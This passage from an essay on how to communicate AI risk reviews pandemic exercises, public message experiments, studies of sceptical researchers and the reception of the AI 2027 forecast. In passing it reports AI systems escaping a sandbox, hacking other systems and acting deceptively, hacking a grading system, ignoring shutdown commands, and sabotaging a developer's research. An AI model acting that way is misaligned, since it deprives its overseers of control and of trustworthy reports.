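Some measurements of trust exist for the 2009 swine flu pandemic. Peretti-Watel and colleagues (2013) compared national surveys in France, where the government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine and vaccinated fewer than one person in ten. The share of adults with an unfavourable view of vaccination rose from under 10% in 2005 to 38% in 2010. Many of those with an unfavourable view objected specifically to the swine flu vaccine. Surveys five years apart also can't separate the effect of the alarm from the effects of the clumsy campaign or the accusations about drug companies. Still, the change was far larger than any in the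 message experiments, and it affected trust in vaccines in general.

"Loss of control" could cause the same trouble as "pandemic". A researcher might use it for a system that ignores a shutdown command in a test, while a listener imagines the end of civilisation. Someone who announces such a failure without saying how severe it is may later be accused of raising a false alarm.

### Two rehearsals in 2019

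From January to August 2019 the US health department ran Crimson Contagion, an exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies and 12 states. In the scenario, travellers bring a new flu virus back from China, the first American case appears in Chicago, 110 million Americans fall ill, and 586,000 die. A draft report that October described officials who did not know who was in charge, states that could not get enough protective equipment, and confusion about closing schools, all of which happened again a few months later with COVID-19.

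On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the World Economic Forum and the Gates Foundation held the Event 201 exercise in New York. Fifteen business, government and health leaders discussed an imaginary coronavirus that passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil and kills 65 million worldwide in 18 months.

Neither exercise changed much before the real pandemic. The first COVID-19 cases appeared about two months after the draft report, which was too soon to build a mask factory, so the lack of change doesn't show that the exercises failed to persuade anyone. But Dark Winter's players had found overwhelmed hospitals and muddled responsibilities 18 years earlier, and many of the same gaps remained. Even officials who accept every finding of an exercise may not get the money to fix the problems.

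Event 201's accuracy led people to claim online, beginning in January 2020, that the organisers had predicted or planned the pandemic. The Center for Health Security had to state that the exercise was not a forecast. The film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* later presented the exercise as evidence of a plot. Like the mock jurors who trusted a detailed witness, the conspiracy theorists seem to have assumed that anyone who described the pandemic so well must have known about it in advance.

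The organisers had published video of the whole exercise, which didn't prevent the theory and gave its supporters clips to use. Nobody seems to have measured how many people came to believe the theory because of Event 201. AI companies face a similar risk if they fund a story about an AI takeover and one of its incidents then happens.

### Getting the disease wrong

Crimson Contagion's designers chose the wrong virus, and Event 201's chose the right virus family but the wrong country. These errors mattered little for findings about masks or who was in charge, because any serious respiratory disease would have exposed the same gaps. The smallpox campaign depended much more on its scenario being right, since smallpox vaccine is almost useless against anything but smallpox and its relatives.

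The independent safety tests requested in the sample pitch would help in some takeover scenarios but not others, because tests for dangerous biological knowledge would not catch a system that sabotages its developer's research. A duty to report serious incidents, or a clear rule about which official can order a company to stop, would help in many scenarios besides the one the speaker describes.

The most lasting result of a president's reading may be the pandemic program that George W. Bush started in 2005. That summer he read *The Great Influenza*, John Barry's history of the 1918 pandemic, and told his staff that the country needed a plan. In November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Again, the book was not the only influence, since bird flu was spreading in Asia and Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed his government. Congress approved a little over half of the money at first, and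 a 2006 law created an agency, BARDA, to fund the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies. BARDA still existed in 2020 and funded COVID-19 vaccines. By contrast, the White House pandemic office that Barack Obama's staff set up after the 2014 Ebola epidemic was not established by law, and the next administration merged it into other offices in 2018.

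## Tests of AI risk messages on the public

Many campaigners doubt that governments will regulate AI without pressure from voters, so they have begun to test which warnings persuade ordinary people. Most of these tests measure which message people prefer or what they believe, and very few measure what they do.

### The case for starting with present harms

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, make the fullest case for leading with present harms, although they take the risk of extinction seriously. They argue that politicians respond to problems voters rank highly, and that years of extinction warnings have not made AI one of those problems. They think warnings about harms to jobs and children could make voters rank AI higher.

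Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction is a poor subject for AI warnings. People avoid reminders of their own death. They underestimate exponential growth, so a story like *AI 2027*, in which AI speeds up its own development, feels unrealistic. They also engage more with information they can connect to their own lives, and nobody has lived through an AI takeover. Psychologists have found all three tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge having no direct evidence of them in reactions to AI warnings.

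Their evidence from Google searches is suggestive at best. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly after the 2023 statement, from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when they rose after news reports linked the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, to conversations with a chatbot. A burst of searches after a single news story is weak evidence of lasting political pressure, and someone who fears an AI takeover may never search for "AI extinction".

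Advocates who want protection from existential risk also need a way to turn public concern about jobs and children into that protection. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that laws prompted by present harms could require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which would help against larger dangers. They admit that the effort could instead get no further than age limits for chatbots.

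A technology founder makes a similar argument in the 2026 forum essay *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. The founder's main precedent is Britain's Online Safety Act, which grew out of campaigning after the death of the teenager Molly Russell. The government has since extended the Act to AI chatbots. But the founder says the overlap between such laws and the rules needed for the most advanced AI is the least proven part of the argument.

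Climate campaigners have used the same approach. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* credits them with making a global problem tangible by tying it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. But fewer cars would reduce both traffic pollution and warming, whereas a ban on sexual deepfakes would not make an AI system less likely to sabotage its developer's research.

### A forced choice between 18 messages

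In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 people in the United States to find out which would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. There were three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each person answered 15 questions. In each question they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling.

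Messages about jobs scored highest on average. The three messages about children also scored well, and their scores were similar. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

In its simplest form, the score for a message in this kind of test is

score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown.

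Each question produces one "most" and one "least", so the scores average about zero and some message has to come last. Participants made these paired choices 15,945 times, so the low rank of existential risk is unlikely to be due to chance. But the rank doesn't show whether messages about it would work. Suppose 5% of people would sign a petition without reading anything, 10% after a message about extinction and 12% after one about jobs. The extinction message would rank below the jobs message even though it doubled the number of signatures.

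The results also don't divide neatly between present and future harms. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of those about inequality and mental health, which are present harms. One unpopular message about an AI therapist lowered the average for the mental health theme, which was otherwise about zero. Each theme had three messages, so a single badly chosen sentence can change the ranking. Even the winning theme has a weakness, because people in focus groups who worried about their jobs tended to think retraining was up to them and rarely saw a reason for political action.

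The test supports talking about jobs instead of extinction. But people judged each message separately, so it provides no evidence on whether talking about jobs first makes people more receptive to warnings about extinction.

### Willingness to act in Britain

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to find out what turns concern about AI into action. Its funding proposal on Manifund, a website for financing projects, described experiments in which different groups would read about different harms. The researchers would measure what people intended to do and whether they took real steps, such as signing a petition.

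*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports the results of the British trial, which Social Change Lab published in March 2026. The trial was randomised and preregistered, and 3,467 adults took part. On an index of willingness to act, messages about environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

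This is better evidence than the forced choice, because the researchers measured people's willingness to act after they had read about a harm. But a score of 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers were willing to act, and the petition figure covers everyone in the trial. The essay doesn't report whether people who read about extinction signed less often than the others, which would be the most useful comparison for a campaigner.

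Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were happening now and affected others they felt responsible for. The founder infers that campaigns should pick specific, local and immediate harms, such as data centres straining the water supply. That may be right, but anger may only be a sign that someone was already inclined to act, in which case a message that made other people angry would achieve less.

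Extinction ranked last in both the American and British tests, but the top message differed. Jobs ranked first in the United States, where nobody tested an environmental message, and far behind the environment in Britain. "Present harms" is therefore too broad a category for an advocate to choose an opening line from. The sample pitch opens with deepfakes of classmates and lost junior jobs, which would probably suit the American participants better than the British ones.

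Some of the essay's other evidence is weak. It compares a London protest about extinction risk, attended by around 300 people, with a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, signed by over 1,800. Attending a protest takes far more effort than signing a petition. The essay also says that the Seismic Foundation, where two of *From Catastrophic to Concrete*'s four authors work, found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the same foundation among polls in which concern held steady at around 60%. The questions may have differed, but neither figure is a safe basis for claiming a trend.

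### Whether extinction crowds out other concerns

Critics of extinction warnings often say that such warnings distract people from harms that are already happening. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms, such as discrimination and misinformation, or about its benefits.

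The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that even after reading about existential threats, participants were much more concerned about present problems such as biased decisions and job losses than about a future disaster.

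This is compatible with extinction coming last in the other two tests, because someone can become more worried about extinction and still find a message about jobs more compelling. The extinction headlines increased belief in the risk but may have done very little to make it a higher priority.

The finding removes one argument against the existential-first version of the sample pitch, since a speaker who opens with loss of control probably won't make the listener care less about deepfakes. But a member of Congress who worries about both may still have time for only one AI bill this year, and we can't learn which bill they would drop by showing headlines to the public.

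### Objections to leading with present harms

*A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* argues that listeners take their cue from the speaker. If speakers seem ashamed of believing that AI could kill everyone, people treat the belief as shameful, but if speakers present it as an obvious and serious threat, people are more likely to take it seriously. On this view, campaigners who talk about deepfakes to avoid mentioning extinction may be helping to make concern about extinction seem disreputable. The advice is based on an advocate's own conversations, and surveys that use written statements can't test it because they don't convey tone of voice.

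Trippenbach and colleagues also mention a case that fits their theory badly. Their list of films that mobilised the public includes *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, although its subject was mass death. They explain that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many remembered the Second World War. If that is why the film worked, even a very frightening catastrophe can mobilise people, but they need a real precedent to find it believable.

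*If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports another public test, in which the most compelling story was a hypothetical one, set in the future, about one identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It beat stories taken from real news reports, which suggests that even an invented catastrophe can be compelling if the story focuses on one person. The comparison isn't quite fair, because someone who invents a story can choose every detail for effect.

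A movement built on present harms could also dissolve once it wins. Residents who oppose a data centre because of its water use may stop campaigning when the company builds it in the next county instead. An advocate who then asks them to support controls on superhuman AI is asking them to back a goal they never agreed to.

### Arguments with and without objections

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal four-round poll of about 570 Americans. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment. They then read one of eleven texts, rated how compelling it was and gave a new estimate.

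In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument without answering them. Of the 40 people whose responses it reports, 21 lowered their estimate, seven raised it and 12 kept it the same, though many of those who lowered it said they found the argument fairly compelling. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall.

This result fits the earlier finding that two-sided messages are less persuasive when they leave an objection unanswered. The support is weak because AI Impacts compared separate rounds of the poll and did not randomly assign people to see the counterarguments. A reader suggested following each counterargument with a reply, as a campaigner would, but the poll didn't include replies.

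Even without counterarguments, the effect was tiny. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least this large (100 people to 75) would occur about 6% of the time.

One of the eleven texts was a decoy. AI Impacts presented it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Although the decoy was among the three worst texts at raising estimates, people rated it among the three most compelling. This casts doubt on the forced-choice test, which also depends on people's sense of what is compelling.

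The argument that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%, did worst. Participants had started with an average estimate of 24% and a median of 11%, so the experts' number was reassuring to many of them. The result therefore doesn't show that people distrust experts, and an endorsement without a number, like the 2023 statement, might have done better.

The most successful arguments were about human affairs getting out of control, such as when people acquire catastrophic tools or events move too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a new kind of agent with its own goals did less well. If that held up in a larger poll, it would be a problem for the sample pitch, which relies on the second kind of argument. But only about 45 people read each text, so the exact ranking is mostly noise.

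### Frightening and hopeful articles

Johanna, a master's student at Oxford who posted the results on an online forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI risk or no article. All three explained that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the dangers, one emphasised promising efforts to reduce them, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

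The frightening article did the most to raise people's assessment of existential risk and their support for a six-month pause in some AI development. Among its readers, 9% rated the risk at the highest level on a seven-point scale, compared with 2% of people who read no article. But people found it less credible than the hopeful article, which partly offset the effect of the fear.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, although the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers were more supportive if they thought regulation would be effective, which is consistent with research on fear appeals. Campaigners might therefore choose one article to convince people of the danger and another to build support for a new agency.

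Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the frightening article may have caused its effects. The mixed article is not a full test of order, because nobody read a version that went from hope to fear.

### A packet of doomsday reading

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects people's views of it. The wording made little or no difference among 718 Americans who read neutral explanations of AI. A speaker who talks about what an AI system "wants" may annoy specialists, but probably won't mislead or frighten ordinary listeners much in one sitting.

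To check that reading could change opinions, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks and major social harms. Afterward, people thought AI was worse for society than they had before and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The researchers report a Bayes factor of about 37 for the drop in confidence, meaning the results were about 37 times more likely if people's answers had really shifted than if they had not. The results were inconclusive on whether the packet changed people's views about humans losing control of AI.

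The change in views of society is more trustworthy than the drop on safety testing, because people answered the same question about society before and after reading. The researchers used different questions about safety testing the second time, which may explain some of the drop. If the drop is real, it is a problem for the sample pitch, which frightens listeners and then asks for safety tests, because frightened listeners may conclude that tests are pointless.

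### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares gave a 13-minute talk, spent about 35 minutes in conversation with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physics teacher who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought.

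About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if companies developed AI largely unimpeded, rose by only about 6 points, and 61% of people chose the same range both times. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose between ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a small shift could move the median by 20 points.

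Kestin and Soares found that people who knew less about the subject beforehand were more likely to move:

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

None of the 15 people with little prior knowledge at the Harvard event lowered their estimate, even though its title was "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", a phrase Trippenbach and colleagues had singled out as likely to trigger people's defences against thinking about death. Soares also had an hour of discussion in which to answer objections, which isn't possible in a one-sentence survey message.

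But these people had chosen to attend a talk about the end of the world, and anyone put off by the title would have stayed at home. Before the talk, 93% of them already agreed with the 2023 statement, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. There was no comparison group, people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the speaker co-wrote the study. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unimpressed. The event shows that opening with extinction can work on newcomers who are willing to listen, but it didn't measure how many people are willing.

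### A real incident before the catastrophe

Engagious, a focus group firm, came closest to testing a complete pitch. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show how they feel about each line. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers two rounds, in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

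Engagious recommends that speakers start with current problems such as lost jobs, data centres and harm to children. Speakers would then describe a real incident, move on to future catastrophes and end with specific regulations, including government tests of AI systems and a duty to report incidents. Engagious reasons that discussing present harms first gives speakers credibility, which makes the catastrophic claims easier to accept.

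The first-round script gave warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason people should worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models online.

According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment, then hacked others and acted deceptively. Most people in the focus groups had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious says future dangers no longer struck them as implausible scaremongering.

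The incident is evidence for the general argument because an AI system acted against outsiders in a way its developers did not intend. This is much closer to a loss of control than a deepfake is. The incident doesn't show that the system had long-term goals or could have resisted a serious effort to shut it down.

These tests can't show whether the order of the script mattered, because nobody heard a version that began with catastrophe. Between the rounds, Engagious changed the evidence, replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising, and had the new script admit that AI risk sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have helped. The August groups may also have been easier to persuade, since Engagious gives neither the number of participants nor their dial scores.

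If anything, the first round counts against relying on order alone. Engagious had planned from the start to open with present harms, and conservatives still found the catastrophic risks implausible. The argument may have needed the incident, which might have worked just as well if it had come first.

An advocate may not need to win that argument to get a law passed. In the first round, people supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked specific measures better than the idea of "more regulation", and some of the men worried that China would not restrain itself. Agreeing with a list of policies in a focus group is easy, but the result suggests that a voter can want safety tests without believing in an AI takeover.

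### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published experiment appears to have randomised only the order of a fixed set of AI claims. The two versions of the sample pitch would be enough for a first experiment. Half the participants would read about present harms first and half about loss of control first, and all would then answer the same questions.

Such an experiment would not need to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size d at the usual level of significance, researchers need roughly

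n = 16 / d²

people in each group. If order matters as much as the typical design choice in O'Keefe and Hoeken's review (a d of about 0.2), 400 people per group would do. For an effect half that size, they would need 1,600 per group, or 3,200 in total. The British trial had more participants than that.

Adding a real incident to half of the pitches in each order would also test Engagious's main idea. The same 3,200 people could show whether the incident helps on average. Finding out whether it helps one order more than the other would take about four times as many people, for a difference of the same size.

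The pitch ends with a request for safety tests, and a difference in support for them between the two versions might come from how well the request fits the sentence before it. In the harms-first version, the request follows the loss of human control, so it sounds like a response to that danger, but in the existential-first version it follows deepfakes and job losses, which safety tests would do little to prevent. To check this, the researchers should have some participants read both orders without the request and answer questions only about the risk.

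## Takeover stories and sceptical AI experts

Machine learning researchers are harder to persuade than the public. They know how training works, many have already heard that AI could kill everyone, and they can spot a technical mistake in a takeover story. Governments also ask them for advice, so a warning that persuades voters but not researchers may have little effect on policy. Only a few small studies have tested warnings on researchers.

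### What researchers like to read

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, gave eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 researchers, chosen at random from those who had published papers at three leading machine learning conferences. The researchers rated how much they liked each piece, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

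The researchers preferred technical pieces by others in machine learning, and their favourite of these was Jacob Steinhardt's *More Is Different for AI*. Joe Carlsmith's talk on power-seeking AI, a version of the general argument, came last. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and wanted to hear from people who build AI. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear or existential risk.

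None of the eight pieces was a takeover story like *AI 2027*. But researchers who find Carlsmith's premises too speculative would presumably object even more to a story in which drones hunt down the survivors.

The ranking is only rough evidence. Everyone went through the pieces in the same order, and Carlsmith's talk came right after Steinhardt's essay, so it may have ranked lower by comparison. Participants knew who had made each piece, and the runner-up was a talk by Vael Gates, who helped run the study.

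Gates and Burns also didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. As one reader pointed out, the two least popular pieces may have been the most direct about existential risk, so researchers may have preferred the others because agreeing with them meant accepting less. In the AI Impacts poll, people rated a decoy argument about music among the most compelling, which is another reason not to assume that people who like an argument have been persuaded by it.

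### A vivid scenario against a sober essay

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closer to testing whether a vivid scenario persuades experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of machine learning papers, and 111 took part. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts:

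- a vivid, emotional near-future scenario from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher
- a sober essay by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook
- an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, mostly about other technologies
- a *WIRED* news article about preventing misuse of AI, which mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction

Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant, and neither were the differences between the texts' effects. Readers found Russell's essay the most convincing. Field suggests reactions were similar because experts hold settled worldviews.

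The sample was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. Since a study needs roughly 16 / d² people per group, Field could reliably detect only

d = √(16 / 22) ≈ 0.85,

which is about one point on the five-point scale. Asking the same people before and after helps, because it removes lasting differences between them. If their two answers correlate at 0.8, the changes vary only √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) ≈ 0.63 times as much as the answers do, and the detectable difference falls to about 0.54. But the average advantage of vivid messages in Blondé and Girandola's meta-analysis was well below that. Field could therefore easily have missed a realistic effect in either direction.

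Detecting an effect of d = 0.2 with before-and-after questions would take about 160 people per text, or 640 in total. At Field's completion rate, that means inviting about 8,000 researchers. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 to a survey, so the experiment is feasible. It would be more informative if the texts made the same claims and differed only in vividness, because Field's texts also differed in author, age and subject. Russell's essay, for example, may have seemed convincing because of his reputation.

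The written objections are useful despite the small sample. One expert complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Others objected to extrapolating from past trends, and one pointed out that if transistors kept shrinking at their past rate, they would eventually be smaller than the laws of physics allow.

### Experts who want a mechanism

Leaving out the takeover story doesn't satisfy every sceptic. AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, and half said 5% or more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher in Amsterdam, later regretted taking part because the questions speculated about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen. He thought such vague ideas distracted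 people from more urgent problems.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey and wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead. For some questions, respondents had to assume that companies would eventually build machines better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts.

One expert objects to a dramatic story, and another to the lack of a mechanism. Both objections make sense if researchers want a mechanism with evidence for its steps, which neither the general nor the detailed version of the sample pitch offers. The model that hacked its own grading system would be a better example for these researchers because they can examine how it happened.

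### An interview and an eight-week argument

In early 2022 Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all of whom had submitted papers to leading conferences. Gates asked what they thought of two arguments: that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intend, and that such systems will have reasons to avoid being switched off. The researchers were split on both.

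Five or six months later, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. These figures are high for a single conversation, perhaps because an interviewer can respond to each person's objections. But there was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" doesn't necessarily mean more concern about AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much longer debate in April and May 2023 between 11 people who were concerned about existential risk from AI and 11 sceptics. They read, wrote and talked to each other online for eight weeks, and the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the debate.

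The concerned group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The institute defined existential catastrophe as extinction or a near-total, lasting collapse of civilisation, which is narrower than a permanent loss of control. The concerned group's small drop didn't come entirely from the debate. Six members lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

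Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. They still disagreed about four things:

- how soon AI will far surpass people at everything important
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction
- whether killing every human would remain difficult even for a very advanced AI
- how well society will respond to the danger

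The sceptics and the concerned group also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly, as it usually has, while the concerned group thought of the large animals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The sceptics also gave less weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. This is sensible, because an argument with more steps has more places to go wrong, but it can lead people to ignore a danger until it has happened.

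The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent tests would find that an AI system could operate by itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only slightly, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The sceptics and the concerned group agreed much more about the next thousand years. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or very low human well-being was 30%, compared with 40% for the concerned group. Some sceptics also thought a 1% risk of catastrophe this century was alarmingly high. An advocate might therefore make more progress with a sceptic by asking what precautions a 1% risk would justify than by arguing that the risk is 20%.

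Only two of the 11 sceptics were specialists, however, so this was not mainly a debate between AI experts. The other nine were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events. Staff at the project's funder and others in the effective altruism community had referred the concerned participants. The project is good evidence that long arguments can fail to persuade thoughtful people, but weaker evidence about machine learning professors.

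### How readers received AI 2027

*AI 2027* reached many more people than any of these studies. Lifland told AXRP that the reaction was larger than he had expected and mostly positive, including from people who disagreed with it but found it worth reading. He was disappointed that few critics wrote good scenarios of their own, since the authors had hoped to start that kind of debate.

Kokotajlo's forecasting record gave readers a reason to pay attention. In 2021 he published a year-by-year forecast of AI up to 2026. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, wrote that it could pass for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years since. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his praise is not independent, but Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* also called the earlier forecast "shockingly accurate" while rejecting much of the new one. Kokotajlo's good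 record earned him a hearing from a critic, as the research on calibration would suggest.

The reviewer agreed that companies were on track to build superhuman coders but disputed how much these would speed up AI research. In the story, 200,000 copies of such a coder make research five times faster. The reviewer argued that AI companies are short of computing power for experiments rather than people to run them. By the story's own figures, the company would have only about 25 advanced chips per copy for experiments. The reviewer estimated that research would go 1.2 to 3 times as fast.

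This exchange is a good argument for detail, because the reviewer could identify the step that seemed wrong and replace its number with another. Someone who had heard only that "humanity could permanently lose control of its future" would have had no specific step or number to correct.

The reviewer's other objections were about politics. The story's American officials are "jubilant" at the prospect of decisively beating China, but the reviewer thought real governments would worry that an opponent facing defeat might do something desperate. The reviewer also found the story less frightening because its catastrophe depended on irresponsible leaders, and would have been more frightened by a scenario in which everyone behaves defensibly and people still lose control.

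The forecasting model behind the story had technical problems too. The blogger titotal criticised one of its main assumptions, that the length of task AI systems can complete will grow faster than exponentially. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks today and needs to reach 2,048 hours, about a working year, which takes 11 doublings. If every doubling takes five months, that takes 55 months. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes

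5 × (1 − 0.9¹¹) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 34 months.

The second assumption brings the date forward by almost two years, and it's hard to tell from a short record of progress which assumption is right. The authors accepted some of titotal's points. They dropped one of their arguments for faster-than-exponential growth and admitted that a graph they had shared did not represent the model's typical results. Lifland still thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting.

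A climate researcher complained online that climate scientists usually get much more outside review before they publish a disaster scenario, and suggested printing experts' comments alongside it. One of the authors replied that about 100 people had commented on drafts, and that Gary Marcus had read one and liked it. But Marcus later published a long list of objections, including the comparison with Linda. Readers can't see what a critic disputes when the comments are private, but they could have if the objections had been printed next to the story. The author said the team might do this in future.

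### The authors change their dates

The authors have revised their forecasts several times. The table shows two authors' median dates for AI that matches top experts at practically all mental work. The last row is approximate because it is based on their statement that their dates had moved by a year and a half.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, when they began the first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
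| April 2025, when they published the story | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

The newspapers that reported a delay had compared the story's most likely year with the new medians. According to the AI Futures Project, they also attributed Lifland's numbers to Kokotajlo, because the project's website showed Lifland's by default. Comparing 2027 with Lifland's 2035 suggests a delay of eight years, but Kokotajlo's median had moved by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half. The forecasters were partly responsible because they had not reported their original medians prominently.

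A few months later they moved their dates earlier again, explaining in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI systems had improved at long coding tasks faster than expected. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* moved the forecasts slightly earlier still. If progress continued at 75% of the story's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, only a few months later than in the story.

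By then the team was using three methods, based on coding tasks, how much AI speeds up programmers, and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave almost the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than it seems, because he had guessed the inputs for each one, and the team acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views.

The team also clarified that its forecasts now assume AI develops as fast as technically possible. That is reasonable, because a forecaster can't easily predict whether governments will intervene. But if AI arrives later than forecast, the team can say regulation slowed it down, which makes the forecast harder to check.

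People who learn from events revise their forecasts, and the team has published its revisions in both directions. A sceptic could still take all these changes as proof that the numbers mean little, since Kokotajlo's median moved from 2050 to 2030 during 2020 alone.

### Most forecasters expected too little

AI progress has been slower than *AI 2027* predicted but faster than most other predictions. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's own forecasts were also too low, even though he had argued in early 2025 that superhuman AI might well arrive by 2030. He expected AI systems to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very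 hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

Some groups did much better over a shorter period. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. The forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points but were fairly close on the other tests. So at least the people who followed AI closely enough to answer such a survey could predict its progress well a year ahead.

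Todd's findings undermine some arguments against *AI 2027*. Inference Magazine's reviewer thought it unrealistic that the leading company would have revenue of $120 billion a year by mid-2027, since OpenAI didn't expect that much until 2029. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 billion by July 2026. The reviewer may still be right about a single company, but the objection no longer looks like a strong reason to dismiss the story.

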